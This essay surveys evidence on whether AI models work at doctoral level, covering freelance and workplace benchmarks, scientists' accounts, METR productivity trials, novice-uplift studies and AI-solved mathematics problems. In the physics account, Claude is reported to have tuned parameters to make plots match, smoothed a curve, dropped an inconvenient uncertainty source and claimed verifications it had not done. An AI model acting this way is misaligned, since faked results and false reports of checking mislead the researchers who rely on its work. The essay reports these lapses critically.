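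When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the agents' failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as truncated videos or empty folders.

Scores have since risen steeply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore matched or beat the freelancer on about 99 of the 240 projects, 13 months after the best agent had done so on six.

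Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But better conditions can't be the main reason, because Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements to the setup. Fable 5 later scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same setup, although its budget was three times as large because it costs more to run.

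Whether 41.3% is high also depends on what people would score. Ties count in the model's favour, as they do in GDPval's win-or-tie rate, so a second, equally good freelancer would score somewhat above 50%, not 100%. The second freelancer's score could be lower if the original freelancers had sold their best old work for use in the index.

The rise may have made it cheaper for a client to try the model first and hire a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. As in Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of an expert's time, the expected cost is that of running the model and checking its work, plus the freelancer's fee times the chance that the model fails. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the client spends all of that and the freelancer charges $600, the expected cost of trying Fable 5 first is $655, even when checking is free. At Fable 5.2's success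 rate and the same budget, it falls to $502. But if checking takes $100 worth of the client's time, it rises to $602, which is $2 more than hiring the freelancer directly.

Checking the work is hard to avoid. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A client would notice the problem only after opening the 3D file.

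The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, whereas the human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human evaluations. The Center attributes the inflated scores to the need to open the files in professional software and use it competently, which is among the things today's agents do worst. As with the benchmarks that Zhu audited, a measure can rank models correctly and still be badly wrong about how good they are.

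It is also hard to predict which projects a model will get right. In programming, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but in the RLI the models' success rate was no lower on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### When every requirement has to be met

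The RLI's evaluators judge a project as a whole. Other tests split the work into requirements and pass it only if the model meets all of them. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and the model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each. It will meet 90% of them on average, but all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the chance for each requirement rises to 97%, the share of perfect reports rises to 54%. Strict scoring can therefore make a small improvement in the average look like a breakthrough, or hide years of steady progress.

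The tests with strict pass marks have produced very different results:

| Test | What the work must do to pass | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Meet the standard for an Epoch employee | No task passed by any of six models (November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Meet every criterion | 3% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Meet every criterion | 30% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
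| ORGWorld | Complete every duty, with no prohibited action | 69.6% of workdays, Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) |

AA-Briefcase tests models on projects that would take people several weeks, with the information spread over thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A busy manager might overlook those errors, so a better model can be harder to supervise even though it makes fewer mistakes.

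APEX-Agents has 480 tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Professionals first acted out whole projects over five to ten days, leaving an average of 166 files per project. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that every task in an APEX-Agents project draws on the same pool of files, whereas in a real company different employees see different things at different times.

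Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, published both kinds of score. In their first results Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0% of tasks fully correct, and it met 39.5% of the criteria on average. These two figures show how badly it failed when it failed. If x is the average share of criteria it met in unsuccessful attempts, then

0.395 = 0.240 + (1 − 0.240)x

which gives an x of about 0.20. The failed attempts met only a fifth of the criteria on average, so most were probably not near misses that a kinder scoring rule would have saved. The criteria cover only what the task can't do without, which makes an all-or-nothing rule easier to defend here than for a rubric that also rewards style.

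The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 40.0% of the tasks, but succeeded all eight times on only 11.0%. On the other 29%, an employer would have received usable work from some attempts but not others. The scores are low partly because the professionals tested their tasks on leading models and made the tasks harder, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

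Some models score above 50% on ORGWorld despite its strict scoring. The benchmark simulates a nine-hour workday at each of 56 companies, with 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook of 29 documents per company, and new tasks can arrive during the day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays, or 39 of 56. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. With only 56 workdays, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 is roughly 57% to 80%, so its lead over Gemini may be due to chance.

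Software decides whether an ORGWorld day counts as a pass. It can check that the agent answered a request and broke no rule more easily than it could check whether an experiment was worth running. Models may therefore do well at ORGWorld's duties and badly at Epoch's research tasks for the same reason they do better at coding than at judgement. Still, an employee who broke a rule on three days out of ten would be in trouble, and the strict pass mark reflects this better than an average would.

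### Does any of this bear on a doctorate?

Most of this work doesn't require a doctorate. A freelancer can animate an advertisement for a tree surgeon without one, and many people with doctorates couldn't do it. If OpenAI claims only that a model outscores chemists on graduate chemistry questions, the model's failure to paste footnotes into a newsletter doesn't refute that claim. Likewise, Fable 5.2's success on 41.3% of the freelance projects is little evidence that it is PhD-level.

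The failures do count against broader claims. Anyone who hires "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" will expect the expert to notice when a spreadsheet is out of date and to copy a document without inventing parts of it. Some of Epoch's tasks also come close to doctoral work. Among the main things doctoral students learn are how to design an informative experiment and how to interpret its results, and the models were weak at both. A first-year student might well make Astra's mistake with the token limit, but a supervisor would expect the student to find it before writing up the results.

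The other main objection is that Epoch is one small organisation with its own house style, that it used only 11 tasks, and that its graders may have been biased. Ho knew he was judging an AI. Hong and colleagues' summary of the October test doesn't mention blind grading, which would have been difficult if the graders were the colleagues who had set the tasks. The RLI's evaluators compare the model's files with the professional's, so they apparently also know which is which. People who expect an AI to make mistakes may look harder for them, and staff who like their own house style may mark down a good chart for being different.

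This bias probably matters most for graphics and writing. It can't explain invented footnotes, or the 22% of runs in one experiment that produced no answer. It also doesn't affect APEX-Agents and ORGWorld in the same way, because software does the grading there. The APEX-Agents judge is a model, but it agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. It could do so because it checks short factual points, such as whether a ratio has the right value, while the judge that failed on the RLI had to assess whole designs.

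Epoch could answer much of the objection by including human work in the test. It could give the same tasks to some new employees and contractors, with one attempt and no feedback. People who had not set the tasks could then grade the human and AI work together, with names removed. If the new employees also averaged 65%, the October result would be better evidence of how hard a first week at Epoch is than of what AI can do. An average of 95% would make it much stronger evidence that the models lack something that ordinary professionals have.

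## Practitioners' reports and the trials that check them

Epoch AI's graders judged finished work. Specialists who use a model in their own field for weeks also see how it produces that work, including which approach it tries first, whether it notices its own mistakes, and whether it still follows rules it accepted days earlier. They can judge its taste (its sense of which questions and methods are worth pursuing), which no answer key can cover. Their accounts are therefore some of the most direct evidence on whether models can do research. But the specialists also choose the problems, help the model, and decide which results to write about.

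### Terence Tao's graduate student

In September 2024 Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave OpenAI's o1 a hard problem in complex analysis. o1 reached a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints, but it made some real mistakes and did not come up with the key ideas. Tao said that using it felt like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (OpenAI, *Terence Tao*, 2026).

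The chemist Andrew White sounded more impressed than Tao that month. In a passage from *Nature* that Human Progress reproduces, White said that chatbots had hardly improved at supporting scientific work after GPT-4 until the o1 series. The two accounts are compatible, because White compared o1 with earlier chatbots while Tao compared it with people.

According to OpenAI, by March 2026 Tao thought that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics "saves more time than it wastes". He used it to search the literature, write code, make figures, run long calculations and test whether an approach was worth pursuing. He considered the models useful assistants rather than peers, and less helpful for deep original ideas. He also warned that they can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step. OpenAI has an interest in publicising the praise, but it also published his reservations.

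Tao's view of the models' problem-solving had risen again by October. In the slides for a talk, Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, wrote that people with enough computing power could now get solutions to many open problems once thought difficult, often without any special expertise. He called AI's performance "extremely jagged", though, and added that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. (A month earlier he and 24 other Fields medallists had objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark, as Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains.)

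FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying at Harvard in November that mathematics is "almost the easiest task for AI to do", but that AI "still cannot write a good textbook". He gives AI most of his coding and literature searches and does the mathematics himself. He divides the work this way because of which skills he wants to keep, so it isn't evidence that a model would do the mathematics badly.

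The comparison with a graduate student made sense for o1, which was worse than a good student at most parts of the work. It makes much less sense for a system that solves open problems but can't write a decent textbook, since no student has that combination of abilities.

### A physics paper in two weeks

One of the most detailed accounts is *Vibe physics* (2026), by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, which Anthropic published on its website. In December 2025 Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations fail at one point of its distribution, and the project was to correct the prediction there.

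Schwartz chose the kind of problem that his department gives to second-year doctoral students, with established methods and a clear endpoint. He was confident that he could solve it himself. He first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they "all failed pitifully". He then coached Claude under rules that allowed him only to type instructions, not to edit its files or paste in his own calculations.

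Three models drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude worked through it. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 of them and written a 20-page draft. The draft soon looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. For a plot of the uncertainties, Claude had dropped one source that seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer.

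The worst mistake was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to establish that this was the problem, but a couple of sentences to get it fixed. Claude also tended to say that it had verified results when it hadn't, and to stop checking after finding one error. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

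Claude was extremely good at other parts of the job. It produced 110 drafts and hundreds of test plots. Once Schwartz told it which standard checks to do, it completed each in about five minutes, while a student might take two weeks. He is proud of the finished paper, which contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test, and he says other physicists are using it.

Schwartz concluded that models had reached the level of a first-year doctoral student around August 2025 and a second-year student by December. He expected them, "by blunt extrapolation", to reach the level of a PhD or postdoc around March 2027. That forecast rests on only two of his own grades, and the next step may be bigger. His advanced students have to choose their own direction and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong, which requires the taste he thinks current models lack.

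His account also shows why a finished result can be a poor guide to the quality of the work. The faked plot and the correct one looked similar, and a grader with an hour to check might well have accepted either. Schwartz says he would also have had to check every step of a new student's first project, but that a student would never have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

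He estimates that AI made him ten times faster. The project took two weeks, and he thinks it would have taken him three to five months alone, which implies a speedup of 6 to 11 times. Mark Bernstein, who had also been using Claude Code, found that the account matched his experience but estimated his own gain at three times. Neither did the same work both with and without AI, so both figures depend on a guess about how the work would have gone without it.

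### How much the expert contributes

OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects similar accounts from mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences, often with the prompts. Half of its fourteen authors work at OpenAI. The paper acknowledges that GPT-5 can make mistakes confidently and "ardently defend them", and that the model's results can depend on small details of the prompt.

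Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function f by taking repeated steps downhill:

x_{n+1} = x_n − η∇f(x_n)

Here ∇f is the slope and η sets the size of the steps. The paper is about how large η can be while guaranteeing that no step lowers f by more than the step before it. The answer depends on L, a limit on how quickly the slope can change. The first version proved that η ≤ 1/L is small enough and that anything above 1.75/L can fail. A second version, which GPT-5 Pro did not have, proved that every η up to 1.75/L works.

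After 17 and a half minutes GPT-5 Pro had a proof for 1.5/L, two thirds of the way across the gap. If D_k is how much step k lowers f, the proof shows that

D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ (3/(2L) − η) × ‖Δ_k‖²

where Δ_k is the change in slope over the step. The squared term can't be negative, so each step lowers f by no more than the one before as long as η is at most 3/(2L). Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. He thinks that some experts would have needed hours for it and most a few days.

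This is better evidence than most such anecdotes for two reasons. Bubeck says it was the first paper he tried, so he didn't search through failures for a success. His only prompt asked the model to improve the condition without adding assumptions. But he chose a question that he knew had a better answer, and a researcher at the frontier usually doesn't know whether one exists.

The physicist Alex Lupsasca had to help GPT-5 Pro reproduce one of his recent results, the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. When he first asked for them, it answered after five minutes, wrongly, that there were none beyond trivial ones. He then opened a new session and asked about the same equation in flat space, which is easier. GPT-5 Pro got that right, and when he repeated the original question, it got that right too.

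Lupsasca knew that the first reply was wrong and which easier problem had the same structure. Someone who didn't know the answer might have believed that reply and stopped there. Bubeck and colleagues describe the model's discovery as needing "minimal domain scaffolding". Lupsasca's prompts were short and contained none of the solution, but the success depended on his expertise.

In *Physics Is All You Need?*, the physicist Nhat-Minh Nguyen supervised Claude Code for 12 working days while it wrote about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. Nguyen logged 15 occasions that called for supervision as they arose, and the agent resolved ten of them by itself. All 15 come from one project, and even if they were a random sample of such problems, the true share that the agent can resolve by itself could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. There was also an established program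 to compare the results with, which a researcher doing something new would lack. Still, a log is a better record of how often the expert was needed than an account from memory, which mostly covers the occasions that stood out.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about trying out new models, published one of the most enthusiastic recent accounts, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He calls it "jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, although the gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

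In one test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which water and park projects towns were planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, so the test shows that the model can write a good plan but not that it can run a company.

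He also had it recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The final website covers 35 major works, and he thinks it would have taken people months. Neither his checks nor other AI models found major errors. But the first version was accurate but dull, the second was a childish game with bells to ring, and the model's confident readings of poems didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. The model identified none of these problems itself, though each took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

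That observation fits Schwartz's experience closely, although the two men used different models on very different work nearly a year apart. It also fits Hong's finding that month that Fable 5.2 met Epoch's standard for employees on none of its tasks, because a user can improve a poor first version by giving feedback, while Epoch's test counts that first version as the result.

Mollick had early access to the model, as he had to an earlier one in June. *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026) describes him as independent and not funded by any AI company, so there is no reason to suspect paid praise. But readers can't check claims based on early access when they first appear, and a company may prefer to give that access to people who are likely to be impressed. Even after the launch, checking can be expensive. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) recommended the essay to sceptics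 as a convincing demonstration, but admitted that he couldn't afford to try the same things himself and was relying on Mollick's honesty.

Even a completely honest writer has to choose examples, so honesty isn't the main problem. Mollick opens the essay with a video that he got by asking the model for "the most impressive thing I can share with people". In June, Mollick (2026) explained in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that many of the best results would interest only a few of his readers, so he showed them games instead. Specialist results would be better evidence than games for a claim about specialist ability.

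Sceptical accounts also need a date. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that coding agents were overhyped. By late January 2026 he was writing about a sudden change in what they could do.

### Developers who thought they were faster

A randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, suggests that specialists often can't tell how much a model helps them. The trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took about two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmers could use AI for each one.

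When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They also asked the developers and outside experts to estimate it.

| Who | When | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
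| Experts in economics | Forecast | −39% |
| Experts in machine learning | Forecast | −38% |
| The developers | Before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers | After the study | −20% |
| Measured result | – | +19% (95% interval: +2% to +39%) |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, when they had needed about 119. They could easily misjudge this because nobody did the same task both ways, so they had to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. Work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time.

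The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. The developers knew their projects extremely well, fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the projects had high standards. Becker and colleagues stress that AI could be useful in many other settings and that newer models might speed up work even in this one. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

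These developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). If Schwartz and Bernstein made errors of the same size, Schwartz's tenfold gain would really be nearly sevenfold, and Bernstein's threefold gain would be twofold. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to physicists, but an error like this is much more likely to reverse a modest claim than a very large one.

### A follow-up that ran out of volunteers

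METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

The trial's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

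An invented example shows how holding back tasks can lower the measured saving. Suppose that 100 tasks take an hour each without AI, and that AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back half of the 40 tasks where AI helps, 80 tasks remain in the trial, and AI cuts their total time from 80 hours to 70. The measured saving is 12.5%.

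Some people nevertheless reported the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. As the software blogger Rob Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*, METR's article doesn't say that. METR does think that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its own estimates are probably too low. But it relies partly on developers' expectations about which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial had shown such expectations to be wrong. Developers might also refuse to work without AI because they find working with it more pleasant, or because they are no longer used to working without it.

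METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The two questions differ because AI changes which work people take on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher used to spend a five-day week on one analysis. With AI the analysis takes four days, and on the fifth the researcher adds an interactive chart that would have taken ten days by hand. That is 15 days' work in five, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the chart makes the week's work only a tenth more useful, the researcher produces only 1.1 times as much value.

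Even the more modest figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the questions about value. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

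METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries another way around the shortage of volunteers. Everyone in this pilot had AI, so participants had no reason to refuse. They all worked on the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The design can show that a newer model helps people more than an older one, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

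### Knowledge that has to pass through a user

Specialists like Schwartz can correct a model because they know the subject. Two trials tested what happens when the user doesn't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions from a set of ten medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They were randomly assigned either to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

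On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people who didn't use them. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, a smaller gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues conclude on their website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

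The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information in return. A correct result needs several things to go right, roughly

P(right) = P(user tells enough) × P(model answers correctly) × P(user picks out the answer)

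If users got each of their two steps right 60% of the time (an invented figure), a model that is right 95% of the time would lead to the right result 34% of the time. A perfect model would raise that only to 36%. In this case, better medical knowledge would hardly matter, but a model that asked good questions and stated its conclusion clearly could help a lot. All three models in the trial are old, and newer ones may well do both better, but a higher exam score wouldn't show whether they do.

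The second trial took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked without human guidance on five biology tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

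Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

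Models helped much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that they raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, often bringing them close to or above the level of experts. The two studies also differ in their participants and tasks, but the contrast suggests that a model can supply the knowledge for a written answer much more easily than the skill that laboratory work requires.

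Between the second week and the eighth, experience made the novices with models more sceptical that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. METR's developers, by contrast, lowered their estimate of AI's speedup only from 24% to 20% after weeks of work with it, when it had actually slowed them down.

### Why a report can't give a rate

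A careful report can establish that something happened at least once. Bubeck's proof is correct regardless of his employer's interest in how people see GPT-5, and one such case refutes the claim that a model can't improve on a result in a research paper. Reports are also the best source on what kinds of failure occur. Nobody would have learned that Claude had smoothed a curve to make it look better if someone like Schwartz hadn't read every line.

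A practitioner's report can't show how often a model succeeds. Suppose 200 specialists each give a model one problem, it solves 5% of them, and only the specialists who succeed write about it. Readers will see ten impressive accounts. They would also see ten if only 20 specialists had tried and the model had solved half of their problems. The accounts might be identical, although the second model would be ten times as reliable. More accounts don't help unless someone also counts the attempts that nobody wrote about.

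Specialists could fix much of this with little effort by listing the problems they plan to try before they start, then reporting every outcome and every hint they give. Schwartz says that since the physics paper he has had four or five projects going at a time, including some ambitious problems, "most of which fail". A list of those problems and what went wrong in each might show more about how close models are to doctoral research than the success did.

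## Solved research problems as evidence

Universities award doctorates for original contributions to knowledge. In 2026 AI models made many such contributions to mathematics, including solutions to problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. "PhD-level" may now understate what models can do in mathematics. However, models are better suited to mathematics than to most other research, and it is often hard to tell how much people contributed to the results.

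### What the models solved

In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that no method can escape this kind of growth, because every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time as

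2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger version. Those arguments have lost their support, although the problems may still be hard.

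The algorithm itself has no practical use. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, it would be no better than trying every setting for 65,536 switches, because the exponent would be exactly n. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method that existing 3-SAT programs use.

Both companies published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

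On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had used an unreleased version of Claude, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

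|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

OpenAI had already announced another famous result on 8 September. Its agents proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the predicted speed becomes infinite at some point. On 6 October, OpenAI released about 700 manuscripts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes them as solving 372 major open problems, including the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

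### Why "PhD-level" may be an understatement

Most people with a doctorate in mathematics never solve a problem that other mathematicians have heard of. A thesis has to contain something new, but it can be a modest extension of earlier work. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, and by the summer of 2026 people had solved one. AI helped to solve two of the others, the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, within eleven weeks of each other.

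Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would have accepted the work "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in which many successful professors never publish.

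Fortnow's experience shows how quickly this changed. Fortnow had no luck with models on open questions, but little more than a year later, in November 2026, admitted to not having imagined in 2022 that AI would find proofs itself within five years.

One objection is that the models combine existing ideas rather than invent new ones. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, says of the Erdős result that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" but "executed like an amazing mathematician". In the same article, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The model may have succeeded partly because it looked where experts had not bothered to.

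This is a fair description of that result, but it hardly counts against calling the model PhD-level. Most theses apply known tools to a new problem, and examiners don't fail a student for finding something that others overlooked. Later results may contain stranger ideas. Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist helping to organise the study of OpenAI's Exponential Time proof, found some of it arguably routine but thought two or three parts looked alien (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ лабораторії Frontier стверджують, що їхні моделі спростували гіпотезу експоненціального часу*).

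The best-known problem that models haven't solved is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. No person has solved it either, so models' failure to solve it doesn't show that they fall short of a doctorate. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. A month earlier, he had argued that it needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own.

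### Most research has no proof checker

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model produces 10,000 attempted proofs that all look convincing, of which ten are correct. The proof checker Lean would reject the other 9,990. Now suppose that the model produces 10,000 claims about biology, of which ten are right, and that a reviewer accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The reviewer would accept about 500 wrong claims along with the ten right ones, so only about 2% of the accepted claims would be true. Finding those ten would take laboratory work.

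A model with a good checker can therefore succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Without one, it has to judge which results to believe, and the agents that attempted AI research were poor at this. Automatic checking also helps developers train models. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) summarises a September column in MIT Technology Review that makes this point about both mathematics and programming. The column also argues that big claims about AI often become less convincing once specialists examine them.

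Lean confirms that a proof follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions describe the intended problem (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this meant checking that the Lean files described ordinary 3-SAT and measured running time correctly. Reading a short statement is much easier than reading a whole proof, so the remaining uncertainty is small compared with that in an ordinary laboratory result.

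### Proofs that nobody can read

A doctoral student also has to write up the work and defend it before experts. Some major AI results would fail that test. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical prose and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten minutes a page, an examiner would need about 20 working years to read it.

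Mathematicians disagreed about how much this matters. In reactions that Romero collected from several news outlets, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. But the Fields medallist James Maynard said the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it properly.

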